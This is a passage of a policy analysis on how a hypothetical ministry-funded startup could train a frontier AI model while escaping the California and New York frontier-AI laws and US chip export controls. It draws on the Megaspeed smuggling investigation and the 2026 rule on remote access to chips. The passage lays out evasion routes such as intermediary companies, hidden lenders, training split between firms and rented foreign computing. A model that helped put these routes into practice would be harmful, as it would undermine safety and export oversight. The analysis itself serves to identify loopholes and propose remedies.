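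### A new company with a ministry's money

Suppose F is a year old, has never sold anything and is funded by M. F is still a frontier developer, because that definition has no revenue test. The heavier duties and the civil penalties apply only if F and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

F had no revenue last year, and even with M's fee it would stay below the revenue threshold next year. If M invests the money instead, it probably doesn't count as revenue.

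That leaves the affiliates. California and New York both define an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a controller with it. Indirect control through intermediaries counts, so a chain of shell companies between M and F would not break the link. (Export law uses a different test, which looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.)

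Neither state defines control. Even a sole customer does not normally control its supplier. A court might borrow from federal securities rules, which define control as the power to direct a company's management through shares, a contract or other means. M would meet that test if it appointed F's directors or could veto F's budget. But M would also have to be a "person", and M's own budget would have to count as gross revenue. New York does not treat M as a person, and California probably doesn't either.

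The affiliate test could still cover F in another way. Suppose M's government controls F and also owns an oil company. The two companies are under common control, and the definition does not require their controller to be a person, so the oil company's revenue would make F a large developer. This might not hold under New York law if a state-owned company counts as governmental. The argument fails in every jurisdiction if the government only buys from F and does not control it.

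This analysis is based on the statutes' wording, and a court could disagree with it. One provision of SB 53 suggests that its drafters would not have wanted F to escape. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the aim of ensuring that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced frontier developers". A company with 280 million dollars for one training run is well resourced regardless of its sales.

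### Training split between two companies

Suppose company A trains a base model with 8×10^25 operations and company B trains it further with another 3×10^25. SB 53 adds the operations used in later modifications to those in the original run, so the finished model, at 1.1×10^26, is a frontier model. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same counting method for New York.

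The frontier developer is harder to identify. A's model was below the threshold, and A did not train the finished one. B trained the finished model, but the definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and B used only 3×10^25 operations. On a literal reading, neither A nor B is a frontier developer, even though the finished model is a frontier model.

A regulator would reply that the definition refers back to the threshold paragraph, which counts the original run, so B is credited with A's operations as well as its own. The rule of liberal construction supports this reply, but the legislature also recorded its wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The literal reading is slightly stronger, because the words "the person has used" would add very little under the regulator's reading. This too is an interpretation of the text. Morrison Foerster's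 summary does not help resolve it, since it concerns the model's total and not B's share.

New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". New York could therefore treat A and B as one person that had used the whole amount if they were following a common plan, but not if B had simply downloaded a model that A published.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are more exact. Under their indicative test, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. B used 37.5 per cent, so it would count as the provider. If B had used 2.5×10^25 operations, or 31 per cent, it would not have met the test, even though the combined training compute would still exceed California's threshold.

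*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for counting a project's cost and compute. Developers would count everything the project spends, including on discarded versions and on any "teacher" model whose outputs train the final one. They would leave out open resources that anyone can get for free, and work that only reduces risks to society. They could make reasonable estimates but would have to file an itemised account for auditors. Crossing either the cost threshold or the compute threshold would trigger regulation, and regulators would update both regularly.

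How a law treats teacher models matters because distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can move much of the computation out of the final training run. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than six million dollars for its V3 model, excluding the teacher. SB 53 does not mention teachers. If F trained a teacher with 9×10^25 operations and then a separate model with 3×10^25, neither would pass California's threshold on its own, although the project would have used 1.2×10^26.

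The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, prefers to count only the end-to-end training run, excluding repeated computations and abandoned branches. That would be easier for companies to calculate, but it would leave out much of what F spends to get a working model.

Casper and colleagues would also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that A and B could not avoid a threshold by passing an openly published model between them. But this would apply only if A and B had a contract with each other. M could instead hire them separately, have A publish the base model and have B use it. Casper and colleagues also suggest counting toward the threshold any open resources that the same developer released in roughly the previous six months, which helps only if the regulator already knows that A and B are connected.

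### Models that stay inside the company

M may not need the model itself. F could keep it, have its own analysts question it, and send M their written reports. F would then arguably never deploy the model to a third party, and so would owe no transparency report in California or New York.

Kwon and Casper study a similar situation, in which companies use their most capable models for their own research and business. They find three gaps in the rules: the scope of the laws is unclear, compliance checks assume the product stays the same, and regulators cannot see what exists inside a company.

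California and New York require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. New York's 2025 version was stricter because it counted any use of a frontier model as deployment, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Under that version, the law would have applied as soon as F's analysts asked the model a real question. Kwon and Casper find the same weakness in a federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to hand over code, data and model parameters on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody.

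The checks are weak because F can keep changing its model. It might train the model every night on documents that M supplies, and each night's change could be too small to report. In both states, the company decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Large developers send regulators a summary of internal risks every three months by default, but not the test results behind it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models ties reassessment to changes in capability rather than fixed dates, but the provider judges whether a change is material.

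The most serious gap for a secret project is that regulators lack information. They need to know a model's training compute to establish that the law applies, and F holds that information. New York's register lists large developers but not the models they run internally. With no revenue, F would not have to register anyway, and it would not have to file quarterly summaries in either state.

Employees could fill part of this gap. Under SB 53, no frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may stop staff who handle critical safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state attorney general or a federal authority. F could not lawfully silence them unless the contract clause for federal work applies. Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations, and note that New York's law has no equivalent protection.

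They also suggest applying the rules according to what a model does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work. That would suit F's case, but regulators would depend on F's own description of what the model does. A limit on the computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, though it might catch harmless work and miss dangerous work.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

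Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulators should choose whom to regulate by the characteristics of the company. Training compute was a reasonable stand-in for capability when nearly all of a model's abilities came from one long training run. OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, also improved when they had more computing power to reason about each question. The small o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding, yet its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold California was proposing at the time.

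Some risks come from how a company operates rather than from a particular model. A company can lose a valuable training method to a spy, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks, whose products can suddenly become dangerous if the company's processes fail, rather than to drug makers, whose products usually stay the same once shipped.

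Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than a billion dollars on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. This test is better than a revenue test at covering a state-funded newcomer, because F has costs from its first day and even planned spending counts. But the billion-dollar threshold is too high to cover F's project. The table compares this test with others, assuming that F has no revenue and spends 280 million dollars on computing.

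| Trigger | Amount for F | Does it catch F? |
|---|---|---|
| California and final New York law: over 10^26 operations, and over $500 million in revenue with affiliates | 2×10^26 operations; no revenue | As a frontier developer, yes; as a large one, only through a state-owned affiliate |
| New York's 2025 version: over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | 2×10^26 operations; $280 million | Yes |
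| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: over $1 billion in research and development | $280 million plus salaries, data and failed experiments | Probably not |
| Their mixed option: one model over 10^26 operations, or over $100 million in training compute | 2×10^26 operations; $280 million | Yes |

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to split their spending among several legal entities, but they argue that courts can already look through such arrangements using doctrines from company, bankruptcy, labour and banking law. They also think evasion would be obvious, because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier. This is convincing for a well-known AI company that moves half its budget into a subsidiary. It is less convincing for F, because evasion is obvious only when the company is already famous, and nobody has heard of F. F's backer is also a government, and its accounts may be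 classified.

They concede that their approach could miss dangerous models well behind the frontier if dangerous capabilities spread widely. M might want such a model, one that can handle a single kind of cyber operation and costs too little to reach any spending threshold.

### Repairs and their cost to ordinary firms

One way to fix this is to put duties on whoever commissions the training. American states could borrow the European wording and cover anyone who has a frontier model developed, including public bodies as far as state law can bind them. A bank that ordered its own frontier model would then have to report alongside its supplier. Few banks spend 280 million dollars on such a model, so the direct burden would be small. But because the compute count includes the original run, the rule could also cover a hospital that paid for a light adjustment to an existing frontier model. Setting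 a minimum share of compute for the new work, like the Commission's one third, would prevent that.

Legislators could also base control on funding. A law might presume that M controls F if M supplies more than half of F's money or computing power, and treat F as large when its backer is a state. If the presumption also covered private backers, many honest start-ups would lose the lighter treatment meant for small firms, because they often depend on one investor or one cloud company. A milder version would require every frontier developer to disclose its main funders in confidence. Large developers will have to file lists of their owners in New York and Illinois, but those lists do not cover customers or lenders, and F would not have to file one.

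Adding up the compute of linked projects would cover A and B. Each firm that built on another's model would have to ask how much compute went into it and record the answer. Casper and colleagues warn that precise figures for open models are often impossible to find. A small company that innocently downloaded A's model should not inherit duties because of a secret arrangement between A and a ministry, so B's duties would need to depend on what it knew. That would protect honest firms, but it would also give M a reason to tell B nothing.

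The simplest change would be to replace revenue with spending on compute, as New York's 2025 version did. That version valued compute at average market prices, which would make it harder for M to hide the size of the project by lending F chips at no charge. Start-ups that spend heavily before they have customers would have to write a safety framework and report on it earlier than they do now. This is a real burden for a young company, but a small one next to a compute bill of more than 100 million dollars.

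California will have an early chance to consider these options, because its Department of Technology must assess the definitions by 1 January 2027. Among other factors, the department must weigh whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Spending on compute is fairly easy to verify, since cloud invoices and electricity bills leave records outside the company. A test based on control would be harder to verify, because the evidence of who directs F would be in F's private dealings with M.

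## Buying restricted chips through intermediary companies

Once a foreign government has refused M the chips, who receives them matters far more than who counts as the model's developer. American export law requires the seller to find out who the buyer is, who owns it and where the chips will go. Most of this information comes from the buyer, so an intermediary company can leave out the real customer, or lie and hope that nobody checks until the chips have moved.

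### From order to delivery

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the export rules. They cover Nvidia's chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan, because "foreign direct product" rules extend American jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The exporter has to work out before each sale whether the sale needs a licence.

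Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5. Since 19 November 2026 they have also needed one for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the new rule also restricts some remote use of chips, but it exempts shipments to the five countries if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and meets reporting requirements.

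The buyer's ownership can also trigger the requirement. A supplier must be licensed to sell to a company in an unrestricted country if that company or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS introduced this test in November 2023. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing much of a later rule that had absorbed part of the test, and exporters were unsure what remained. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the test still applied, according to CM Trade Law, a blog of the law firm Crowell & Moring. A seller charged over a shipment made in the year before that confirmation might argue that it misread the rule in good faith.

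The Entity List restricts companies by name. An exporter needs a licence to supply a listed company, and BIS will probably refuse it. A newly formed company is not on the list, and for years a listed company's subsidiary was not covered either unless BIS had named it separately. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. After a trade truce with China, BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025. The suspension was due to last until 9 November 2026, so whether the rule applies today depends on whether BIS has extended the suspension.

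Suppose company M is based in a country under the embargo. If M owns the intermediary, F, through a holding company in Singapore, the ultimate-parent test should identify the connection. But if two Singaporeans own F, and M lends it money and promises to be its main customer, F has no parent in M's country. M's influence then comes from debt and sales, which the test doesn't cover. F would still need a licence to send the chips on to M, but the original seller might see nothing wrong with the order.

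| Step | Who checks what | What an intermediary can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The seller asks who the buyer is and who owns it | A backer who holds no shares |
| Licence | The exporter screens the buyer, and BIS reviews any application | The real user behind the named end user |
| Resale | Each reseller is supposed to repeat the screening | A customer several sales away from the manufacturer |
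| Shipping | Customs officers see the declared goods, recipient and destination | A second journey after delivery |
| End-use check | Officials visit to compare the chips with the paperwork | Chips that leave after the visit, or boxes that nobody opens |

### Megaspeed's growth

The most closely watched case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. Its filings, as described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), show that it began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, relays a New York Times investigation that describes 7Road as a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. That account dates the Singapore unit to 2023, the year the filings give for the name change.

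Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023, now owns all of Megaspeed. The filings list the same two people as the only officers of both companies. Megaspeed's assets rose from 33 million dollars in 2023 to 3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to 294 million. These figures justify questions about Megaspeed's backers, but they do not show that it smuggled anything, because rapid growth on borrowed money is common among companies that rent out AI chips.

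Megaspeed's filings did not reliably show who ran the company. They listed Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, as managing director for eight months in 2023. But American and Singaporean officials interviewed her as chief executive in 2025, and Singapore's home affairs ministry says she had also been chairperson and one of the company's key controllers. Mint reports that Singapore police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that understated her role. They did not find enough evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. The warning is the firmest official finding of concealment in the case, but it concerns who controlled the company, not where its chips were.

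Much of the hardware went to Malaysia. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* reports that The New York Times found in trade records more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, between June 2024 and June 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites a Bloomberg figure of at least $4.6 billion for the Megaspeed group's total imports of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would buy about 115,000 chips, slightly more than F needs for its two-month run.

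UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a Financial Times report that subsidiaries of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, lent Megaspeed money in June 2024 and that Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Both statements can be true, so a test based on ownership can miss Chinese loans and customers.

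### The investigation

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. According to dpa-AFX's summary of the official chronology, investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement officials. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

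Nvidia had also tried to inspect the equipment. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that data centres often keep new machines in their boxes for weeks or months. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then added Megaspeed to the list. Unopened boxes may just be awaiting installation, but an inspector cannot count the chips inside them.

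The no-sell listing may not have stopped the supply. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix continued to receive large shipments for another eight months, either from Nvidia or through third parties. Nvidia argues that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to Nvidia. These could show what officials told the company. In RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), the former White House official Chris McGuire asks whether the listing covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. If it named only the parent, Nvidia left the same gap that the Affiliates Rule was meant to close in the Entity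 List.

In November 2025, five months after the no-sell listing, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senators confronted him with this statement at the hearing. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he answered that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips.

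Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that his government had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix and had seen no evidence that it broke Malaysian law. The Business Times asked the ministry whether it had inspected Megaspeed, as the company said, but had received no reply by publication.

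The Commerce and Justice departments confirmed the criminal investigation in mid-November 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice*, 2026). They had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed by then. The statement does not identify which regulations or chips are at issue, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (27 November 2026).

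The confirmation followed press reports that some American officials suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. According to dpa-AFX, US intelligence memos alleged that the Ministry of State Security had recruited her to target Jensen Huang, with whom she had a personal relationship, and influence him to limit exports of AI chips. Jensen Huang says he gave her no confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. Officials disagree about the evidence, and the attorney general said in November that investigators had reached no conclusion. China's foreign ministry called the claims "entirely groundless". Even if true, the claims would connect a Megaspeed executive to the Chinese state but would not show that the state ordered the company's purchases.

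### The Entity List, and what came after

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but it does not find that any of them diverted chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, asking in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) whether Nvidia sold to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies". Megaspeed rents out computing power and has hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, so it is not a shell company in the ordinary sense, whatever investigators find about its chips.

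One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Commerce named Megaspeed's parent and its subsidiaries individually. It would have to do this if the Affiliates Rule were still suspended, but it might do it even if the rule were in force.

The department left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends the Entity List to more foreign-made goods. McGuire argues that without it the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, because most of them are foreign-made. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Tom's Hardware) argues, however, that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide. On that reading, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips, and the listing still affects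 access to the strongest ones because BIS will presume that it should refuse a licence.

Singapore is separately investigating Megaspeed and six individuals. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so it has to find a breach of Singaporean law, such as fraud or a false declaration. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said after the listing that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around American controls. Singapore has also barred Alice Huang from returning.

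At the December hearing, Jensen Huang accepted that smugglers had moved computers with Nvidia chips into China, but blamed "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia's China-Related Chip Risks* (2026).

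### Smuggling cases and estimates

Prosecutors have had more success against smaller intermediaries. According to the joint statement, 17 defendants in six investigations have been charged over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The statement does not identify any of them as a Megaspeed defendant.

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips and had received more than $50 million from China. They had falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and their destination.

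The following month, prosecutors announced charges in Florida against four people accused of using Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that prosecutors said had never handled a property deal, to buy chips for China. About 400 Nvidia A100s allegedly reached China through Malaysia and Thailand before the authorities stopped later shipments. More recently, the authorities arrested a Californian man accused of smuggling chips worth more than 300 million dollars. He faces up to 20 years in prison.

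Court cases cover only the chips that investigators found. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025. A single buyer who got every smuggled chip could complete M's run in about nineteen months at the think tank's lowest estimate, and in less than two months at the median. But many buyers share the chips, so the totals do not show that anyone has assembled a cluster of that size.

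Sales figures can also mislead. The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO probe and Singapore ties* explains that customers use Singapore for invoicing while Nvidia ships the products elsewhere. This helps explain why such a small country accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. In one quarter of 2025, American customers ordered more than 99 per cent of the controlled data-centre products billed there.

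The claim closest to M and F concerns DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the chip controls, and that it was helping China's military and intelligence services. The official was anonymous and published no evidence. Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips, and has separately said it had no reason to believe DeepSeek obtained controlled products from Singapore. As of late November 2026, the United States had not put DeepSeek on the Entity List. The government may have diplomatic reasons for waiting, so the delay is weak evidence about whether the accusation is true.

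### Profit or state direction

The public record better supports a commercial motive than state direction. Restricted chips are worth more in China than their official price, and Hsu's guilty plea shows that chips were traded illegally, but not that a ministry ordered the trade. Alibaba had its own business reasons to lend to a supplier of computing power. State investors in 7Road could have influenced its Singapore unit, but their shareholding does not prove that they told it what to buy.

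The Chinese government also has legal ways to help its companies get chips. RadarOnline's *Howard Lutnick Agrees to Testify on Nvidia After Subpoena Threat* (2026), a tabloid report of figures from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved licences covering nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese companies. Not all of these chips have necessarily been delivered, but the number approved is more than six times the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. A state that can expect licences on this scale has less reason to smuggle the same types of chip. It would still have reason to smuggle chips that Washington refuses to license, or chips for a project it wants to hide from American officials.

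An investigator would need to see how F made its decisions to tell whether the state was directing it or it was simply seeking profit. If F sells to whoever pays most, it is probably a trader. If it turns down better offers so that M's laboratory gets the chips at cost, and M covers F's losses, F is in effect buying for M. Orders from M that specify the number of chips and the model to train would be stronger evidence of state direction. The investigator could also check usage logs to see whether one state laboratory had the machines to itself or dozens of companies rented them.

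Tolerance, which Maurer calls sanctioning, would leave less evidence. If customs officers repeatedly released suspicious shipments, especially after warnings from abroad, that would suggest tolerance, but corruption or incompetence could produce the same pattern. US prosecutors rarely need to determine whether a foreign state wanted the smuggling, because it is a crime either way.

### Possible remedies

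Suppliers could investigate their customers more thoroughly. CM Trade Law tells exporters to look for the people who ultimately benefit from a company, not just its registered owners. To catch F, suppliers would also have to ask who lent it money and who had promised to rent its chips. Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and created a board committee on export controls, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

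The main objection to relying on suppliers' checks is that a supplier loses revenue whenever those checks stop a sale. Requiring suppliers to share their no-sell lists with the government, including the subsidiaries covered, would make it harder for them to refuse a customer under one name and supply it under another. But it would also do more harm to an honest company that a supplier wrongly suspects. The Legal 500 warns that a supplier can already cut off a customer without any official notice, which is serious for a small cloud business that depends on one manufacturer.

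Location checks would reduce the dependence on paperwork. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to send a chip a coded message from a trusted server and time the reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and the chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which is too close for it to be in mainland China.

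Location checks get no response from chips that are in sealed boxes or that their owners have disconnected. The authorities would need to set a deadline for switching chips on and a rule for treating a lack of response as suspicious, and some honest operators would have to explain power cuts and broken servers. Customers may also fear that the mechanism could be used to spy on them or disable their chips, a concern Chinese regulators raised with Nvidia in 2025. Nvidia says it has deployed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling. No location check would help if F kept the chips in Malaysia, as it promised in its papers, and let M use them from abroad.

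More inspectors could check more hardware. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security counted one BIS export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region with more large data centres than one person can visit regularly. But inspectors need the host government's consent, and Singapore and Malaysia enforce their own laws rather than America's. Repeated visits to check serial numbers would be more useful than a single count, because F could move the chips the day after the inspectors left.

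Extra staff would not help much if the government were slow to act on what they found. BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List seventeen months later. With 100,000 chips, F could have completed M's training run eight times during those seventeen months.

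## Renting computing power and model access from abroad

If F kept its promise, all 100,000 chips would stay in the Malaysian building named on the export papers, and inspectors would find every one there. M's engineers would use them over the internet from a country under the American arms embargo. M would send in its training text and, two months later, copy out the finished model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte disk.

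Export controls handle rented computing power badly because their drafters designed them for physical goods, which customs officers can locate and inspect. M can use rented chips without the chips moving or changing owners, so the sale and shipment that normally trigger a licence requirement involve only F.

### How renting stayed outside the rules

For years BIS treated supplying computing capacity as a service outside the export regulations, because the supplier sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to BIS advice quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS's 2023 headquarters test covered chips exported to third countries "for an entity" based in China or Macau, but did not expressly state whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it.

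Companies acted as though renting computing power abroad was allowed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips while data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. Smuggling probably explains some of the imports, but a Chinese company had less reason to smuggle chips home if it could rent them nearby, apparently without breaking the law. Megaspeed developed its business in this market.

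The Biden administration tried a broader approach in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and controlled some finished models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters would have needed a licence to send the parameters of the most advanced closed models, those trained with 10^26 operations or more, to many countries.

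That control would have applied to the two terabytes M wanted to copy out. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a cloud company could be liable under it for aiding a customer's violation, and so should ask whether the customer intended to export the model.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect in mid-May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody ever had to comply. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

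### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which carries the number RIN 0694-AK50, formally rescinds the diffusion rule and applies export controls to rented computing power. (Its text refers to "Super Intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, because a recent executive order requires the term.)

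The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere abroad if the exporter knows the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to certain companies. TPP, or Total Processing Performance, is the American measure of a chip's computing power. The companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides applications case by case.

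Several provisions make the requirement harder to avoid:

- Separate sites count together if a network links them so that they work as a single pool of computing power.
- A data centre that starts serving such companies after its chips arrive needs a licence too. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.
- Exporters must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, and whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the operator cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.
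- BIS can tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence for particular customers or destinations.

The only notable exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or content for online shoppers and social media users. The computing power must serve no other purpose, the system must not generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement. The exemption saves retailers a lot of paperwork, but it depends on what people run on the chips. The same chips could also train a language model, and regulators would need usage logs to tell the difference.

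Data centres that were already supplying "significant" computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule leaves open which arrangements qualify. A customer that already had 100,000 H100s on 19 November could finish M's run in about 58 days, a month before the deadline.

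The separate licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries added in November applies whatever the chips are for. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), American-owned recipients are exempt as long as suppliers report to BIS every month, starting on 1 December. But an American-owned data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company.

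### Was renting ever lawful?

BIS maintains that the 2023 restriction always covered some rentals. It considers a chip to have been "for" a Chinese company if the company bought it directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements contestable.

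A company that relied on BIS's published advice about computing services could fairly say that the agency had contradicted itself. BIS's best reply is that it licensed only the export of the chips, not the service, and that an exporter who knew a Chinese company would take most of the capacity knew whom the chips were for. That reply is fairly strong if the Chinese customer commissioned the data centre, but weak if it signed up a year after the chips arrived. Whether Chinese companies' training in South-East Asia between 2023 and 2026 broke the law or used a gap in it may therefore depend on when each customer signed its contract and what share of the capacity it took.

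Nvidia seems to have used the same dividing line. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that early in November the company told data centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese firms. This is a loose limit for a large site, where a Chinese customer could rent 49,000 of 100,000 H100s and complete a run like M's in four months.

BIS's authority for the new rule is also uncertain. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it express power over cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale sees BIS's support for the bill as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new statute. BIS can answer that the rule still applies to the chips, which it clearly has authority to control, and that a licence can depend on what the buyer will do with them. This argument is strong for new shipments but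 less persuasive when BIS claims that a Malaysian operator "transfers" a chip by giving a new customer a password, since the chip's owner and location have not changed.

The rule's origins suggest disagreement inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

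### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 16,000 TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which implies the same TPP per chip. The H100's actual speed is about 989 trillion operations a second, so closer estimates are 15,800 TPP per chip and a threshold of 760 chips.

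At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years

M's model needs twice as many operations and would take about 21 years.

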